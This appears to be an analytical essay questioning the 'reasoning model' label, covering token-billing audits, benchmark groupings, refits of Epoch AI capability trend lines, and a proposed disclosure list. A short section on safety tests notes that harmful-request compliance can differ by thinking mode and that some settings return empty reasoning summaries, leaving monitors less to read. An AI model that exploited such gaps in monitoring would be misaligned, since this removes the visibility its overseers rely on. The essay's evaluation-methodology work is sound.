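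Researchers have proposed several ways to check whether a company inflates its count of hidden reasoning tokens. In one, *CoIn* (2025), the company turns the tokens into digital fingerprints and combines them in a structure that lets an outside auditor verify their number. The auditor also checks whether the hidden text is relevant to the answer. The method detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time in the researchers' tests, but it needs the company's cooperation.

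*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) proposes PALACE, a method customers could use themselves. A trained model estimates the length of the hidden reasoning from the prompt and the answer, and a much larger figure on the bill would look suspicious. But reasoning length varies a lot between subjects and styles of prompt, so a large discrepancy may have an innocent explanation.

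Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Token Inflation* that existing audits cannot guarantee accurate billing because they depend on evidence the company controls. This is a reason to treat a billed token count as the company's own statement, but it is not evidence that any particular company overcharges.

### Kimi K2 among the non-reasoning models

Artificial Analysis classes the July 2025 Kimi K2 model as non-reasoning and says it answers "without extended chain-of-thought reasoning". It reports a score of 57.0% for the model on the 2025 AIME, compared with Moonshot's own figure of 49.5%.

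Kimi K2 probably wrote out a good deal of reasoning to get either score. GPT-5.5, released nine months later, solved only 39% of competition mathematics problems when it could not write any steps. The two tests may have used different problems, but it would be surprising if the older model had done better without writing steps. The description on the page could still be accurate, since "extended" doesn't refer to a fixed length.

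There is little direct evidence of how much Kimi K2 writes. In *GardenBench*, a model listed as Kimi K2 used over 3,000 output tokens, while Claude Fable 5 achieved similar accuracy with fewer than 1,000. But Moonshot has sold several models under the K2 name, some with a thinking mode, so this figure may not describe the original. One early user quoted in thezvi's *Kimi K2* said the model had no long chain of thought and "does not yap". Both accounts could be right if the model answers everyday requests briefly but writes much more on competition problems. The number of tokens behind the 57.0% would be more informative than the label.

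The label also determines which models Artificial Analysis compares K2 with. The company compares non-reasoning models only with other non-reasoning models, but it compares reasoning models with both kinds. Its *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de Kimi K2* calls K2 above average because it scores 13 on the company's index, against a median of 12 for non-reasoning open-weight models of similar size.

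A different comparison group could reverse that verdict. For example, if the group consists of K2 at 13 and four models with invented scores of 9, 11, 12 and 15, the median is 12 and K2 is above it. If three reasoning models with invented scores of 18, 21 and 23 join the group, the median rises to 14 and K2, still at 13, is below the median.

Separate groups are useful to a customer who needs quick replies and may not want a list dominated by models that spend half a minute reasoning. But a non-reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens in its answer has an advantage over more concise models in the same group, and readers can't tell why from the label. Grouping models by measured delay or token use would serve that customer better.

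The reasoning label covers an even wider range. The current results of *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning efficiency, include these averages for mathematics:

| Model | Average tokens |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4,100 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 6,700 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 53,100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, maximum effort | 87,900 |

The last model wrote about 21 times as much as the first. A more specific name can reduce this problem. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs Claude Sonnet 5* lists Claude Sonnet 5 as six entries with different settings, and Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4 (32k thinking)* (2025) puts the maximum number of reasoning tokens in the title. Neither solution is complete, because the amount of reasoning a tester allows can differ from the amount the model uses.

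### Epoch AI's two trend lines

Epoch AI reports that scores on its capability index rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones. Each rate is the slope of a straight line fitted to record-setting models, 13 for the reasoning group and 10 for the non-reasoning group.

The classification by release date leaves out at least one model that would have changed the non-reasoning line. Kimi K2 scored 140.58, almost three points above GPT-4.5, the last record on that line. But K2 came out after GPT-4.5, so the rule counts it as a reasoning model, as it does GPT-5.5 Instant.

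Refitting the lines to the published scores shows how much such decisions matter. The figures are points per year, rounded to whole numbers.

| Change to the data | Non-reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 14 |
| Kimi K2 counted as non-reasoning | 7 | 14 |
| Both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted as reasoning | 6 | 15 |
| OpenAI's five "pro" models left out | 6 | 13 |
| GPT-4 left out | 11 | 14 |

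Reclassifying individual models hardly affects the result. Adding GPT-5.5 Instant to the non-reasoning line along with Kimi K2 still gives about 7. The starting point matters much more. Without GPT-4, the reasoning line rises only about a third faster than the non-reasoning line, rather than more than twice as fast.

GPT-4 has this much influence because it came out almost a year before the next model on the line, Claude 3 Opus, which scored only 0.3 points higher. Epoch AI began with GPT-4 because it considers it the first genuinely frontier model in the data. But much of the difference between the two rates comes from that slow year, which ended before OpenAI released o1. The remaining nine non-reasoning models cover only 12 months, so their rate of 11 is uncertain too.

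The "pro" models also show that the reasoning line reflects more than improvements in the underlying models. OpenAI designed these versions to spend more computation on each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scored three points higher than GPT-5.5, which came out on the same day. At 14 points a year, that difference equals about two and a half months of progress.

Epoch AI found evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in the earlier report that this analysis builds on. Two separate lines predicted those measures best overall, but several smooth, accelerating curves also did well. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning with checkable answers is easiest to apply. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It also had only about a year of data from before the first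 reasoning models.

The evidence for faster progress since 2024 is therefore fairly good, at least in those subjects, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that longer written reasoning caused the improvement. Nous Research found that successive closed models tended to use fewer tokens, while newer DeepSeek and Qwen models used more. Most of the models on the reasoning line are closed, so their scores may have risen while their reasoning became shorter. We can't test this with Epoch AI's classification, because it records when a model came out and not how much it wrote.

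### Safety tests in more than one mode

A single safety score can be misleading if customers can choose between modes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model complies with 1% of harmful requests in thinking mode and 5% in non-thinking mode. A test that used each mode equally would report 3%. If customers sent 90% of their requests in non-thinking mode, the real rate would be

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 1% = 4.6%

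Testing only in thinking mode would give a result of 1%. Someone trying to misuse the model could deliberately choose the weaker mode, so the worst result matters as well as the average.

Reasoning models may also fail differently from other models. Akimitsu checked 42 models individually and sorted them into those that reasoned by default, those that could reason but didn't by default, and those with no reasoning mode. Adding an irrelevant passage to the economics problems lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, with no detectable difference between models with and without reasoning. But models with no reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer, whereas reasoning models changed theirs from one attempt to the next. If unsafe behaviour varies in the same way, a tester who tries each request only once could miss it in a reasoning model.

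The settings also affect what a human monitor can see. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, the setting with the most hidden reasoning returned an empty summary in 7% of cases, and another setting did so in 50%. The prompts and the effort level both differed, so the study doesn't show which caused the gap. Still, a monitoring method tested under one setting may have much less to read under another.

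### What to publish instead of the label

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) shows how little space a better description needs. Its results table puts the number of output tokens next to each score. On the 2025 AIME, for example, the standard model in thinking mode scored 93.1% with 16,000 tokens, and a version called Speciale scored 96.0% with 23,000. Companies and testers could replace the reasoning label with a few facts of this kind:

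- the exact model version, hosting company, thinking mode and effort setting, including any defaults
- the typical number of visible and hidden tokens per answer, and how widely it varies
- accuracy at several token limits, with the share of answers that each limit cut off
- the number of parallel attempts, the tools available, and whether a router or another model handled any requests
- whether the model had reasoning training or learned from a reasoning model's outputs
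- safety results for every mode that customers can choose, and for the lowest and highest effort settings
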